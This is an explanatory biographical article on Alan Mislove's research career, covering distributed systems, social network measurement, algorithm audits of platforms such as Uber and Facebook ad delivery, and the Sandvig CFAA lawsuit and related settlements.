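# Alan Mislove: career from Rice University to Northeastern and the White House

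## Training at Rice and Max Planck, and the rise at Northeastern

Alan Mislove is a professor of computer science at Northeastern University in Boston and senior associate dean for academic affairs at its Khoury College of Computer Sciences. Northeastern describes his research as centred on algorithm audits. An algorithm audit tests an automated system by varying its inputs and recording its outputs, usually without access to its code. For example, an auditor might run the same search from two accounts that differ in one respect and compare the results. Mislove and his collaborators have audited search engines, online shops, a ride-hailing app and Facebook's advertising system. In 2023 and 2024 he worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science and technology.

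His training was in distributed systems, the branch of computer science concerned with making many separate machines work together.

### Rice University and the institute in Saarbrücken

Mislove took all three of his degrees at Rice University in Houston. According to his CV, he finished a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics in May 2002, a master's in December 2004 and a doctorate in May 2009. The master's date is slightly uncertain because Rice's archive catalogues the thesis as Mislove (2005), *POST*, and the Network Science Institute, a research centre at Northeastern, also gives 2005. Both dates would make sense if he finished the thesis in December and the library processed it in the new year. Peter Druschel, a distributed systems researcher, advised the master's and the doctorate, and Krishna Gummadi joined as second advisor for the doctorate.

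Much of Mislove's doctoral work took place in Germany, at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, which opened at the end of 2004. His CV lists no post there, but the addresses on his papers roughly show when he was there. *POST*, the 2003 paper in which Mislove, Post and colleagues first described their messaging system, gives Rice as the address for both Mislove and his advisor, Druschel. *Experiences in Building and Operating ePOST, a Reliable Peer-to-Peer Application*, their April 2006 paper on the working version, gives only the German address for Druschel but both addresses for Mislove. Mislove seems to have followed his advisor to Germany.

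Mislove was at the institute as a doctoral student. *Glasnost* (Gummadi, Dischinger and colleagues, 2008), the website of a measurement project there, lists him under "Students", and the Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* places him in Druschel's group. In his doctoral thesis, *Online Social Networks* (2009), he thanks three people for making "living in Germany while finishing a Ph.D. at Rice" easier. MPI-SWS counts him among its alumni, as "PhD 2009", in the Saarland Informatics Campus' *MPI-SWS alumni in leadership positions*, although Rice awarded the degree. None of these records gives exact dates for his stay or establishes whether the institute employed him.

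### A mail system without servers

Mislove's master's thesis grew out of POST, a peer-to-peer messaging system in which users' desktop computers shared the work, with no central server. File-sharing networks already ran this way, but their users put up with slow downloads and failures. Mislove and his co-authors wanted to know whether the same design could support a service people depend on, so they built an email system, ePOST, on top of POST.

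In ePOST, the sender's machine signs and encrypts a message and puts it into a distributed hash table, which stores data across the members' disks. The table assigns the message a numerical key, and the machines whose ID numbers are closest to that key each keep a copy. If one of them fails, the system makes a new copy elsewhere. The sender's machine also stores a delivery request, and the machines that hold the request subscribe to a channel in the recipient's name. When the recipient comes online, her machine announces itself on that channel and collects the waiting mail.

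Mislove and colleagues had the system in regular use from January 2004. Two years later it ran on 295 machines, most of them part of PlanetLab, a shared testbed for network research. Nine people at Rice and MPI-SWS relied on it as their main email and eight more kept it as a second account. The authors say they had used it as their own primary mail for over two years. (On his website Mislove gives six months, perhaps a figure from an earlier stage.)

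The experiment had too few users to prove that the design would suit the public, and the authors had not tried to attract many. It did reveal failures that nobody had planned for. Over about three months, the PlanetLab network split into disconnected pieces 110 times. The original design had no provision for this, and the pieces rejoined only when machines restarted or someone stepped in by hand. The copying scheme held up better. On one day 89% of the PlanetLab machines failed, and most of the stored mail remained available. The authors concluded that most of the trouble came from wrong assumptions in the underlying components.

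### Mapping social networks without the companies' data

During his doctorate, Mislove turned to studying systems that other people had built. In 2007 he, Marcon and colleagues published *Measurement and Analysis of Online Social Networks*, which they believed to be the first large study to compare several online social networks. Most sites hesitated to release even anonymized data, and signing non-disclosure agreements with several competitors at once seemed neither practical nor desirable, so the team collected the data through the sites' public interfaces.

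Scripts on 58 machines downloaded each user's list of friends and added any new names to a queue of users to crawl. The crawls ran between October 2006 and January 2007 and collected data on 11.3 million users and 328 million links.

| Site | Main use | Users | Links | Estimated share of the site's users | Links that ran both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | Photographs | 1.8 million | 22.6 million | 26.9% | 62.0% |
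| LiveJournal | Blogs | 5.3 million | 77.4 million | 95.4% | 73.5% |
| Orkut | Contacts | 3.1 million | 223.5 million | 11.3% | 100% |
| YouTube | Videos | 1.2 million | 4.9 million | Unknown | 79.1% |

A crawl that reaches a quarter of a site might miss the interesting part, so the team checked its Flickr crawl against 100,000 randomly generated account numbers. Of these, 6,902 belonged to real users. The crawl had missed 5,043 of them, but only 250 of the missing users had links into the network already crawled, and most of the rest had no outgoing links. Orkut was harder to crawl because it limited how fast any one internet address could download pages, and the team stopped after more than a month, having reached 11.3% of the site. A crawl that stops early picks up too many well-connected people, so the team warned readers not to extend the Orkut results to the whole site.

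The four networks had much the same structure. Most users had few links and a small number had very many, a pattern called a power law. On average, between 4.25 and 5.88 links separated two users, compared with about 16 for pages on the Web. The users who created the most links were mostly the same ones who received the most. The top 1% on each measure overlapped by more than 65%, compared with less than 20% on the Web, because a popular news site seldom links back to the pages that link to it. Each network had a dense core of well-connected users, which connected many small, tight clusters at the edge.

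In his thesis, Mislove extended the work to six networks with over 50 million users and 400 million links. In one chapter, he analyzed Facebook data about Rice students, who tended to link to others in the same residential college or year. Given as few as 20% of a community's members, an algorithm could identify the rest with high accuracy by comparing links inside the group with links leading out of it. This matters for privacy because a student's friends could reveal information the student had left off their profile.

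### Ostra

The thesis also presented two systems. PeerSpective added pages that a user's friends had viewed to ordinary search results. Ostra, which Mislove, Post and colleagues had presented in 2008 in *Ostra*, was a defence against spam that penalised senders through their relationships with other users. It did not rely on filtering messages by content, which sometimes discards mail that people want, or on charging a fee for every message, which would need a payment system.

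Each link between two friends has a credit balance that starts at zero and must stay within limits, say from −3 to +3. Suppose Anna wants to write to Carla, a stranger, and both of them know Ben. Ostra finds the chain from Anna through Ben to Carla and reserves one credit on each link before delivering the message. If Carla accepts the message, or doesn't rate it within a few days, Ostra cancels the reservation. If she marks it as unwanted, Anna owes Ben a credit and Ben owes Carla one. Ben's total balance stays the same, while Anna is one credit closer to her limit. When all of her links reach the limit, she can't send any more messages.

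Balances also drift back towards zero at a fixed rate, so that an ordinary person who now and then annoys someone does not lose access for good. In the simplest version, with one balance per person, this gives a ceiling on the rate of unwanted messages:

d × |L| + S

Here d is the daily rate of decay, L is the lower limit on the balance, and S is the rate at which the sender receives messages and marks them as unwanted. With a decay of 10% a day and a limit of −3, a sender who receives no unwanted messages can send about one every three days.

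Ostra attaches the balances to links because people can open as many accounts as they like. A spammer gains nothing by creating a hundred fake accounts and linking them to one another, since every path to a real person still has to cross one of the spammer's few links with real people. An attacker might also try to cut off a group of innocent users by exhausting the links around it. Mislove and his co-authors thought this was unlikely to succeed on a large scale, because the dense core seen in the 2007 measurements of real social networks leaves so many alternative paths.

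They acknowledged Ostra's drawbacks. It needs a network that people join by invitation, recipients have to rate their mail or let the software infer ratings from what they delete and answer, and people with few friends easily run out of credit. They tested it on records from a social network and an email system, not on a live service.

### The BitTorrent study

Unlike the work described above, the 2008 study of BitTorrent, which was not part of the thesis, tested companies' conduct. There had been reports that some internet providers were secretly stopping customers from uploading with BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol. Providers did not disclose their policies, and Dischinger, Mislove and colleagues pointed out in *Detecting BitTorrent Blocking* that customers had no tool to find out for themselves.

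The team built a small program that anyone could run from a web page. According to bit-tech's *How to detect BitTorrent blocking* (2008), the program imitated BitTorrent traffic in both directions, on a port (a numbered channel for internet traffic) commonly associated with BitTorrent and on another chosen at random. The institute's servers recorded every packet. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems' *Glasnost* counted a connection as blocked only if both ends received a "reset" instruction, which breaks off a connection, and neither end had closed it. In that case, a machine between them must have forged the instruction.

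This was effectively an algorithm audit. The researchers varied the traffic they sent, recorded what happened to it, and inferred a hidden rule without seeing the provider's equipment. The New York Times covered the findings on Comcast and Cox, two large American providers, in May 2008. In July, Gummadi, Dischinger and colleagues (2008) reported that blocking at Cox stayed fairly high even at weekends, which is hard to reconcile with blocking only at busy hours. By November, Gummadi and colleagues found that blocking had fallen markedly over six months at Comcast, Cox and StarHub, a provider in Singapore.

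It is hard to say whether the test contributed to the fall, since a loud public argument over network neutrality was going on at the same time. The samples also came from volunteers, who may well have run the test because they already suspected interference. The rule detects only forged resets, so it would not detect a provider that merely slowed BitTorrent down.

### From assistant professor to interim dean

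In March and early April 2009, while looking for a tenure-track job, Mislove gave the same talk at five universities, including Northeastern, and at AT&T's research laboratory. He started at Northeastern as an assistant professor in September 2009, became an associate professor in July 2015 and, according to his CV, a full professor in July 2019. He also co-founded a Boston company, Janys Analytics, where he was chief data architect from 2011 to 2018, and spent the academic year 2015–16 as a guest professor of economics at Copenhagen University.

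Mislove moved into administration early, becoming associate dean and director of undergraduate programs in August 2016, a year after his promotion to associate professor. He held that post until June 2020, then moved to faculty affairs, and in January 2021 he also became senior associate dean for academic affairs. He was interim dean of Khoury College from July to December 2021 and returned to his post as senior associate dean in January 2022.

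### What the prizes were for

In 2011 Mislove received his first major award, a National Science Foundation CAREER grant for promising junior faculty, worth $450,000 over five years. The project, "Systems for the emerging patterns of content exchange", was in the same line of work as his doctorate. In 2017 SIGCOMM, the networking group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave its Test of Time Award to the 2007 study of social networks.

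CRLite won the IEEE Cybersecurity Award for Innovation, also in 2017. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates. The issuer can revoke a certificate if, for example, someone steals its key, but browsers rarely check for this, as Mislove notes on his website. CRLite sends browsers the full set of revocations in compressed form, so they can check a certificate without contacting a server.

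Two of Mislove's papers won Applied Networking Research Prizes from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), which studies the long-term development of the internet. The 2018 prize honoured a paper on how to evaluate QUIC, a fast-changing protocol for carrying web traffic. (Mislove's CV places that paper at the 2017 Internet Measurement Conference in its list of publications, but at a 2018 security symposium in its list of awards.) The 2019 prize honoured a study of DNSSEC and the role domain name sellers play in its adoption. DNSSEC adds signatures to the internet's address book to prevent forged entries.

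Four of these five awards are for work on network systems and security, and the fifth is for measuring social networks. None is for an audit of discrimination. The smaller conference prizes in the CV do not change this, although it is not always clear which paper won. At the 2018 security symposium, for instance, Mislove had one paper on attacks against internet traffic control and another on Facebook's explanations of its ads. He does not specify which won the distinguished paper award, but neither concerns discrimination. Timing partly explains the lack of awards for discrimination audits. His papers on bias by race and gender date from 2017 onwards, the CV's list of honours ends in 2019, and the Test of Time Award came ten years after the paper it honoured.

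## Audits of online platforms and the people behind them

Five years after the BitTorrent study, Mislove began applying the same approach to websites and apps. He did most of these audits with two sets of collaborators. He studied search results, prices and ratings with Christo Wilson, a fellow computer scientist at Northeastern, and Facebook's advertising with Piotr Sapiezynski and, on some papers, Aleksandra Korolova. The companies have since changed their systems, so the findings describe the platforms as they were at the time.

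### Christo Wilson: search, prices and ratings

In 2013 Mislove, Wilson and five co-authors measured how much Google personalized its search results. Many people feared a "filter bubble", in which users see only what an algorithm expects them to like, but there was little data on it. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) extended the work to Bing and DuckDuckGo.

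Noise made personalisation hard to measure. Two identical searches can return different results because the index has just changed, because different data centres handled them, or because the company is running a test. The previous search can also affect the results. When the team searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google added results about the chain in Hawaii. After controlling for such effects, the team found that personalisation changed 11.7% of results on average for 200 Google users and 15.8% for 100 Bing users. They then created accounts that differed in one feature at a time, such as profile details or search history. Only being logged in and the location of the user's IP address made a measurable difference.

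The Uber study examined in more detail how the ride-hailing company raised fares at busy times. Uber multiplied its normal fares by a "surge multiplier", so a $10 ride cost $18 at a multiplier of 1.8. Uber argued that higher prices brought more drivers onto the road and put off some passengers, but it published no data on supply or demand.

For *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Chen, Mislove and Wilson wrote a script that imitated the passenger app, and they ran 43 copies of it. Every five seconds, each copy sent Uber a location and received the eight nearest cars, the expected wait and the surge price multiplier. The copies covered midtown Manhattan for two weeks in April 2015 and then downtown San Francisco for another two. They estimated supply by counting cars, and demand by counting cars that disappeared. The second count overstates demand, because cars also disappear when drivers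 stop working. They tested the method on a simulated app that replayed records of New York taxi rides, and it detected 97% of the taxis and 95% of the disappearances.

Prices surged 14% of the time in Manhattan and 57% of the time in San Francisco. Uber had divided each city into areas and recalculated each area's multiplier every five minutes. Most surges ended within ten minutes, so it often paid to wait. It could also pay to walk. Around Times Square, passengers could have found a lower multiplier in a neighbouring area 10–20% of the time. (The authors describe a cut of 0.5 in the multiplier as a 50% saving, but that is 50% of the normal fare. A passenger whose multiplier fell from 2 to 1.5 would pay 25% less.)

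Surges seemed to work mainly by discouraging passengers. When one area had higher prices than its neighbours, slightly more new cars appeared there, but demand fell sharply, and in five of the six areas studied a larger share of cars drove away. In ProPublica's *Uber's Surge Pricing May Not Lead to a Surge in Drivers*, an Uber spokeswoman said that the study used "extremely limited, public data" and that the company's own analysis showed surges attracting drivers. Both could be right, because Chen and colleagues measured what cars did over a few minutes in two city centres and accepted that the effect on a whole city might differ. For example, a driver who always works on Friday nights because fares are high would not appear to respond to any particular surge.

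The audit also found a bug. In February 2015 the multiplier changed at regular five-minute intervals, but by April individual copies of the app were briefly receiving a different multiplier, usually for 20 to 30 seconds, so two people standing side by side could see different prices. The different multiplier was always the one from the previous five minutes. In August the researchers sent Uber their logs, and its engineers quickly traced the problem to a fault that sent out-of-date multipliers to random customers. They were fixing it when the paper went to press. The old multiplier was usually lower, so most customers affected by the bug benefited from it.

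Uber required drivers to agree not to collect data from their version of the app, so the researchers did not sign up as drivers and worked out the surge areas from other data. On the project's website, Chen and colleagues published maps of those areas but said that Uber's terms of service prevented them from releasing the rest of the data. Mislove later joined a lawsuit over whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, could be used against research of this kind.

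The next study with Wilson, *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016), followed 1,641 best-selling products over four months to find sellers whose prices closely tracked a target, such as the lowest price on offer. It identified 543 sellers who were probably using software to set prices. These sellers offered fewer products than others but received far more customer feedback, which suggests higher sales. They also won the "Buy Box", the default offer on a product's page, more often, even when they weren't the cheapest. The study could not show that the software caused their success, since large, well-run sellers may be more likely to use it.

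The partnership turned to race and gender with Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*. The team collected about 13,500 profiles from TaskRabbit, where people hire help with household jobs, and Fiverr, which sells online services such as logo design. Human labellers judged each worker's race and gender from the profile picture, as a customer might. On both sites, workers perceived as Black had worse ratings than similarly qualified workers perceived as white. On TaskRabbit, perceived race and gender also correlated with a worker's place in the search results, but which group ranked lower varied by city. The data could not explain why. For instance, the team did not know where customers lived, so a preference for hiring locally could look like racial bias in a segregated town.

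### The pymetrics audit

In *Algorithm Audits*, a page on his website, Wilson distinguishes "permissionless" audits, which researchers carry out without the company's knowledge or consent, from collaborative ones. The studies above were permissionless. In 2020, Wilson, Mislove and two doctoral students conducted a collaborative audit with pymetrics, a startup that used machine learning to screen job candidates for employers. According to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), the audit took three months.

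The company said it adjusted its models before use to satisfy the four-fifths rule, a benchmark in US hiring guidelines under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. If 50% of men pass, for example, at least 40% of women should too. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues examined the company's process and concluded that it did what the company claimed.

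pymetrics paid for this. It signed a research contract with Northeastern, and the university set the money aside for the audit team. Wilson also had to promise not to work for any of the company's competitors before he could see its source code and data. On the other hand, the company did not know in advance which tests the team would run, according to *Algorithm Audits*. The four auditors wrote the audit report themselves, but four of the eight authors of the academic paper that followed, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), came from pymetrics.

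The audit's scope was narrow. A model can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still pick poor employees, or treat people unfairly in ways the rule does not measure. MIT Technology Review's *Auditors Are Testing Hiring Algorithms for Bias, but There’s No Easy Fix* (2021) raised both concerns about hiring audits in general. Companies can also overstate a narrow result. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) reported that another hiring firm, HireVue, publicised an audit that covered only one test for early-career candidates, and that critics called it a PR stunt.

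The pymetrics auditors responded to such doubts by publishing the contract, the non-compete agreement and a lightly redacted version of their report. The academic paper also recommended ways to keep audits independent while giving companies a reason to take part. These disclosures let outsiders judge the arrangement but don't remove the conflict of interest. The team chose its tests independently, but its funding and the paper's authorship were not independent.

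### Piotr Sapiezynski and Aleksandra Korolova: who sees an ad

Sapiezynski co-authored the 2013 Google study. He completed a doctorate at the Technical University of Denmark in 2016, according to the *Students* page on Wilson's website. Mislove took him on as a postdoctoral researcher in April 2017 and as a research scientist in August 2019. Korolova, then a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, worked with them on the best known of the Facebook studies.

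That study depends on the difference between ad targeting and ad delivery. Advertisers target an ad by choosing who may be shown it, such as all adults in North Carolina, and the platform then delivers it by choosing which of those people actually see it. Whenever Facebook had space to show a user an ad, it held an auction among the advertisers whose target audience included that user. The highest bid did not always win, because Facebook also considered how likely people were to respond to the ad and how relevant it seemed to that user.

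By 2019, journalists and researchers had shown that advertisers could use targeting to exclude people by race, and Facebook had agreed to restrict targeting for housing, job and credit ads. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues asked whether ad delivery could still produce a skew, with two ads aimed at the same audience reaching groups that differed in racial or gender makeup. The team included two researchers from Upturn, a non-profit group, and spent more than $8,500 on ads.

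#### Budget and image

The budget alone affected the gender mix of an ad's viewers. When the team ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, men made up more than 55% of viewers at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them.

To test the effect of content, the team paired an ad for bodybuilding with one for cosmetics and gave them the same budget, timing and target audience. With no text and a blank image, the bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was 48% male and the cosmetics ad one that was 40% male, presumably because they linked to different websites. Adding text and a headline had little effect. Once the team added the pictures, though, the bodybuilding ad's viewers were more than 75% men and the cosmetics ad's were more than 90% women.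 (Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for bodybuilding is 80% or 91%.)

The skew was there from the start, which suggests that it didn't arise from men clicking on the bodybuilding ad early on and Facebook then showing it to more men. When the team swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, while men's and women's click rates hardly changed.

The team then made photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. They used these images in ads aimed at all US adults. The audience was about 60% men when the hidden picture showed something stereotypically of interest to men, and about 45% men when it showed something stereotypically of interest to women. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically.

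#### Estimating race from voter records

Facebook told advertisers the gender and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers inferred race using North Carolina's public voter records, which list it. They divided the state's main media markets into two groups, one around Raleigh and the other around Charlotte, and uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from the Raleigh group and 400,000 Black voters from the Charlotte group. If someone on this list saw an ad in Raleigh, they were probably white.

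Suppose one ad reaches 1,000 people on the list, 600 in the Raleigh group and 400 in the Charlotte group, so its audience is an estimated 60% white. A second ad, run at the same time to the same list, reaches 300 in the Raleigh group and 700 in the Charlotte group, for an estimated 30%. The skew between them is 30 percentage points. This difference is more informative than either percentage alone because, if more of the Black voters use Facebook, that would affect both ads equally.

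Another possible explanation is that people around Raleigh, whatever their race, were more interested in the first ad. To check this, the researchers made a second list with Black voters from the Raleigh group and white voters from the Charlotte group. If the first ad's appeal was purely regional, it would again reach 600 people in the Raleigh group and 400 in the Charlotte group, but now only the 400 would be white. Across both lists, 1,000 of the 2,000 viewers would be white, and the apparent skew would disappear.

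#### Jobs and housing

The team advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and targeted the same audience with every ad for 24 hours. Ads for lumber jobs reached users who were 90% male and 72% white. The users reached were 85% women for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. For janitor ads, they were more than 65% women and more than 75% Black. The job ads all faced the same competition from other advertisers, so competition alone could not explain these differences.

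Housing ads showed little gender skew, but their estimated audiences ranged from 73% Black for luxury rentals to 51% Black for cheap houses for sale. A control ad unrelated to housing also reached an audience about 72% Black, which suggests that the ads for cheap houses were the unusual ones.

The racial figures for housing are more reliable than those for jobs. The researchers ran the housing ads on both versions of the voter list, but ran the job ads on a single larger list with no reversed version. Regional differences in demand for certain jobs could therefore explain some of the racial skew in the job ads. This problem does not affect the gender figures, which came directly from Facebook.

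The study also could not show how Facebook delivered other companies' ads. The researchers wrote their own ads, ran them for a day or less and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. An employer's ad with a different picture, budget or goal might have reached a different audience. The researchers argued that real job and housing ads probably showed similar skew, but they could not measure it without Facebook's data. They were concerned about housing and jobs, where US law prohibits discrimination in advertising, and did not claim that all skew was wrong or illegal.

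Before the paper came out, Facebook had said the US housing department, which was suing it, had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. Afterwards, the company said it was examining the system and considering further changes. It also asked the authors to label their racial figures as estimates, and they agreed. In the same revision, they corrected their own statement that 40–50% of their ads reached people outside the chosen regions, as the true figure was about 10%.

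### Later Facebook studies

Ali, Sapiezynski, Korolova, Mislove and Upturn's Aaron Rieke next studied political advertising in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2021), buying Facebook ads for candidates of both main US parties. Facebook tended to show each ad to people it expected to share the candidate's politics, and charged more to reach people on the other side. These effects were strongest for campaigns with small budgets.

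Sapiezynski and Mislove did two more studies without Korolova. The first tested Special Ad Audiences, a tool that Facebook introduced after a 2019 legal settlement. An advertiser could upload a list of customers, and Facebook would find similar people. For housing, job and credit ads, it did this without using information such as age and gender. The researchers gave the tool deliberately unbalanced lists and compared the results with those of the ordinary version. The new audiences were still biased, in some cases almost as much as the old ones, probably because other information indirectly reveals users' age and gender.

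The second study, in 2022, examined "implied identity", meaning the apparent race, gender and age of the person pictured in an ad. Because real photographs differ in other ways too, the team also used computer-generated faces. Facebook showed pictures of Black people to more Black users, and pictures of older people to older users. But it did not always match users with people like themselves, and men over 55 saw a disproportionate share of the ads with young women. An employer who chose a picture to signal that everyone was welcome could have unknowingly narrowed the audience for the job ad.

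### Giridhari Venkatadri: phone numbers given for security

Mislove studied privacy with Giridhari Venkatadri, his doctoral student from 2017 to 2020. Facebook let advertisers upload lists of phone numbers or email addresses and show ads to the matching users. Venkatadri, Mislove and two colleagues wanted to know where Facebook got the phone numbers it used for matching. They added numbers to test accounts in various ways, then used the advertising tools to check whether an advertiser could reach the accounts through those numbers.

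Their results became public in 2018, and the paper appeared in 2019. Advertisers could target people by phone numbers they had given Facebook only to receive login codes for two-factor authentication. They could also use numbers that people had never given Facebook, if a friend had uploaded a contact list containing them. The strictest privacy settings did not prevent either.

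## Use of the research in court, in Congress and by regulators

Many audits need test accounts with invented details, which most websites forbid in their terms of service. In June 2016 Mislove and Wilson joined a lawsuit against the US government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because prosecutors could read the law as criminalizing such accounts.

### Sandvig v. Sessions

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought the suit for four academics and a media company. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois wanted to test property websites for racial discrimination, and Mislove and Wilson wanted to test hiring websites. The fifth plaintiff, First Look Media Works, published the news site The Intercept. The defendant was the US attorney general, so the case's name changed from *Sandvig v. Sessions* to *Sandvig v. Barr* when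 Barr took office.

Mislove and Wilson planned to post invented jobs and have invented job seekers apply for them. They would vary the applicants' race, gender or age to see whether the site ranked them differently. They would use each job title to warn real people not to apply, and would delete the jobs and accounts afterwards.

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorised access. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, and a later one up to ten. If a website authorises only people who obey its terms, anyone who signs up under a false name may be breaking the law. For most of the case the plaintiffs accepted this reading. They argued that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protected their research anyway.

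In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed most of the case, including the broader claims that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was too vague and that it let private companies write criminal law. He ruled that recording public web pages with software did not break the law, because the researchers were entitled to see those pages. He also allowed bots, which he treated as tools for collecting faster what a person could collect by hand. Creating fictitious accounts did fall under the law, because they opened up information that other visitors could not see. Only Mislove and Wilson planned to create such accounts on hiring sites, and the only claim to survive was theirs, that punishing them for doing so would violate their right to free speech.

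The government then argued that the two men faced no real threat. Both had testified that they had no "concrete plans", and they had done similar research before. Mislove also testified that he worried a great deal about exposing his students to the risk of prosecution. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section did not expect the department to prosecute such harmless research, but would not rule it out. Bates found the threat credible enough to let the case continue.

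Bates read the law more narrowly in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), decided in the US District Court for the District of Columbia two years after his first ruling. He held that people access a website without authorisation only if they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password that proves they are entitled to enter. Mislove and Wilson would not bypass a gate, because they would log in to accounts they had created themselves and pay any fees. Bates did not consider terms of service a gate because they are long, change often and give people poor warning of what is criminal. Enforcing them through criminal law, he wrote, would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". Courts must also choose the narrower reading when a criminal law remains ambiguous, and in this case that reading let Bates avoid a constitutional question.

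Bates denied both sides' motions and dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was not a crime. He stated that he ruled "without reaching this constitutional question", so Mislove's website and Northeastern University's biography of him are inaccurate in saying that the suit "successfully challenged the constitutionality" of the CFAA for research on online discrimination. In practice the plaintiffs still got most of what they wanted, and late in the case they had told the court that a narrow reading of the law would satisfy them.

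In the ruling, Bates did not decide whether a website could withdraw its permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter, or whether using a real company's details to pass an identity check would break the law. Wilson had once used borrowed business information on CareerBuilder, a job site, but he and Mislove both declared that their new research would not involve this. Companies could still bring civil claims after the decision.

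According to the ACLU of DC's web page *Sandvig v. Barr*, the plaintiffs appealed because the ruling was only one judge's opinion and no order stopped the government from prosecuting them. They dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States*. The justices held by six to three that people who are authorised to obtain information do not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for an unauthorised purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2021 account of the case. The ACLU of DC takes this to mean that breaching terms of service does not violate the CFAA. That is probably too strong, since the justices left open whether a contract can put information off limits.

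In 2022 the Justice Department also told prosecutors that "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" was no longer enough by itself for federal charges, Northeastern University's *It's no longer a federal crime to probe online platforms for discrimination* reported. Wilson called this "a veiled reference to our lawsuit". Mislove welcomed the change but thought there was "still a lot of risk", partly because the policy did not apply to civil suits.

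### Phone numbers and the $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Most of the case was unrelated to Mislove's work, but one charge closely matched his study with Venkatadri. The FTC alleged that Facebook had asked people for phone numbers to secure their accounts without properly telling them that it would also use the numbers for advertising. The settlement banned Facebook from using numbers given for security in this way, but it did not address the study's other finding, about numbers taken from friends' contact lists.

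Mislove says on his website that his work "identified behaviors that were addressed in" the FTC's settlement with Facebook. This is accurate, and he does not claim that the FTC relied on the study. The agency confirmed in March 2018 that it was investigating Facebook, about six months before the phone number findings became public, so the study cannot have prompted the investigation, though it may well have led the agency to include the phone numbers.

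### The Fair Housing Act case

The research on skew is more closely connected to a case under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing ads. In March 2019, the US housing department formally charged Facebook under the act over both ad targeting and ad delivery. Ali and colleagues released their study shortly afterwards, so it did not prompt the charge, but it did provide outside evidence to support it.

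The case later passed to the Justice Department, which sued Meta, formerly Facebook, in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act allowed. It also agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a system to reduce skew by race and gender in how those ads were delivered. Sapiezynski and Mislove had found bias in Special Ad Audiences, and Mislove's group had also measured the skew in delivery.

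Mislove had avoided making legal accusations. When the group showed that ad delivery was still skewed after an earlier settlement restricted targeting, he said in Northeastern University's *Facebook's ad delivery system still discriminates by race, gender, age*, "We're not accusing Facebook of being in violation of the settlement".

The biographies differ on the research's role in the 2022 case. On his website, Mislove again mentions only behaviours that the lawsuit addressed, whereas Northeastern University states that the Justice Department "used" his research. That is plausible, given the overlap between the research and the lawsuit, but the university does not explain how the department used it. Northeastern also calls the case the Justice Department's first "charge against an algorithm", although the charge was the housing department's and the Justice Department filed a lawsuit against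 Meta.

### How VRS works

Meta applied its new system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), to housing ads, as the settlement required, and voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed outside test of VRS. Mislove took no part in it. Korolova was one of its four authors, so the evaluation was independent of Meta but not of the research that led up to the settlement.

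VRS compares the people who could see an ad with those who do. The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. VRS counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears on someone's screen, so people who see more ads count for more. It then works out each group's share of the eligible audience's impressions and its share of the impressions for the ad in question. The "variance" (a different quantity from the one statisticians call by that name) is half the sum of the gaps between them:

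variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's impressions, but women receive 62% of an ad's impressions and men 38%. Both gaps are 12 percentage points, so the variance is 12%. Meta would have to move 12% of the ad's impressions from women to men to close the gap. For race, the sum covers Black, Hispanic and white users and a fourth group for everyone else. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

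The settlement required 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions to have a variance by gender of no more than 10%, and 81% to meet the same limit for estimated race. It also required 84.5% of these ads to have a variance of no more than 5% for gender, and 61% to meet that limit for estimated race.

To meet the targets, VRS intervenes in Meta's ad auctions, which rank the competing ads by a total value:

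total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is an estimate of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Meta usually sets the bids itself, within the advertiser's budget. As a housing ad runs, VRS repeatedly measures the ad's variance and applies a multiplier to the bid for each user, which raises or lowers the ad's chance of winning. A machine learning model uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance figure to predict whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance. VRS doesn't receive the individual user's race or gender. The advertiser sees neither the adjustment nor its effect on the price.

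### What VRS did to reach and cost

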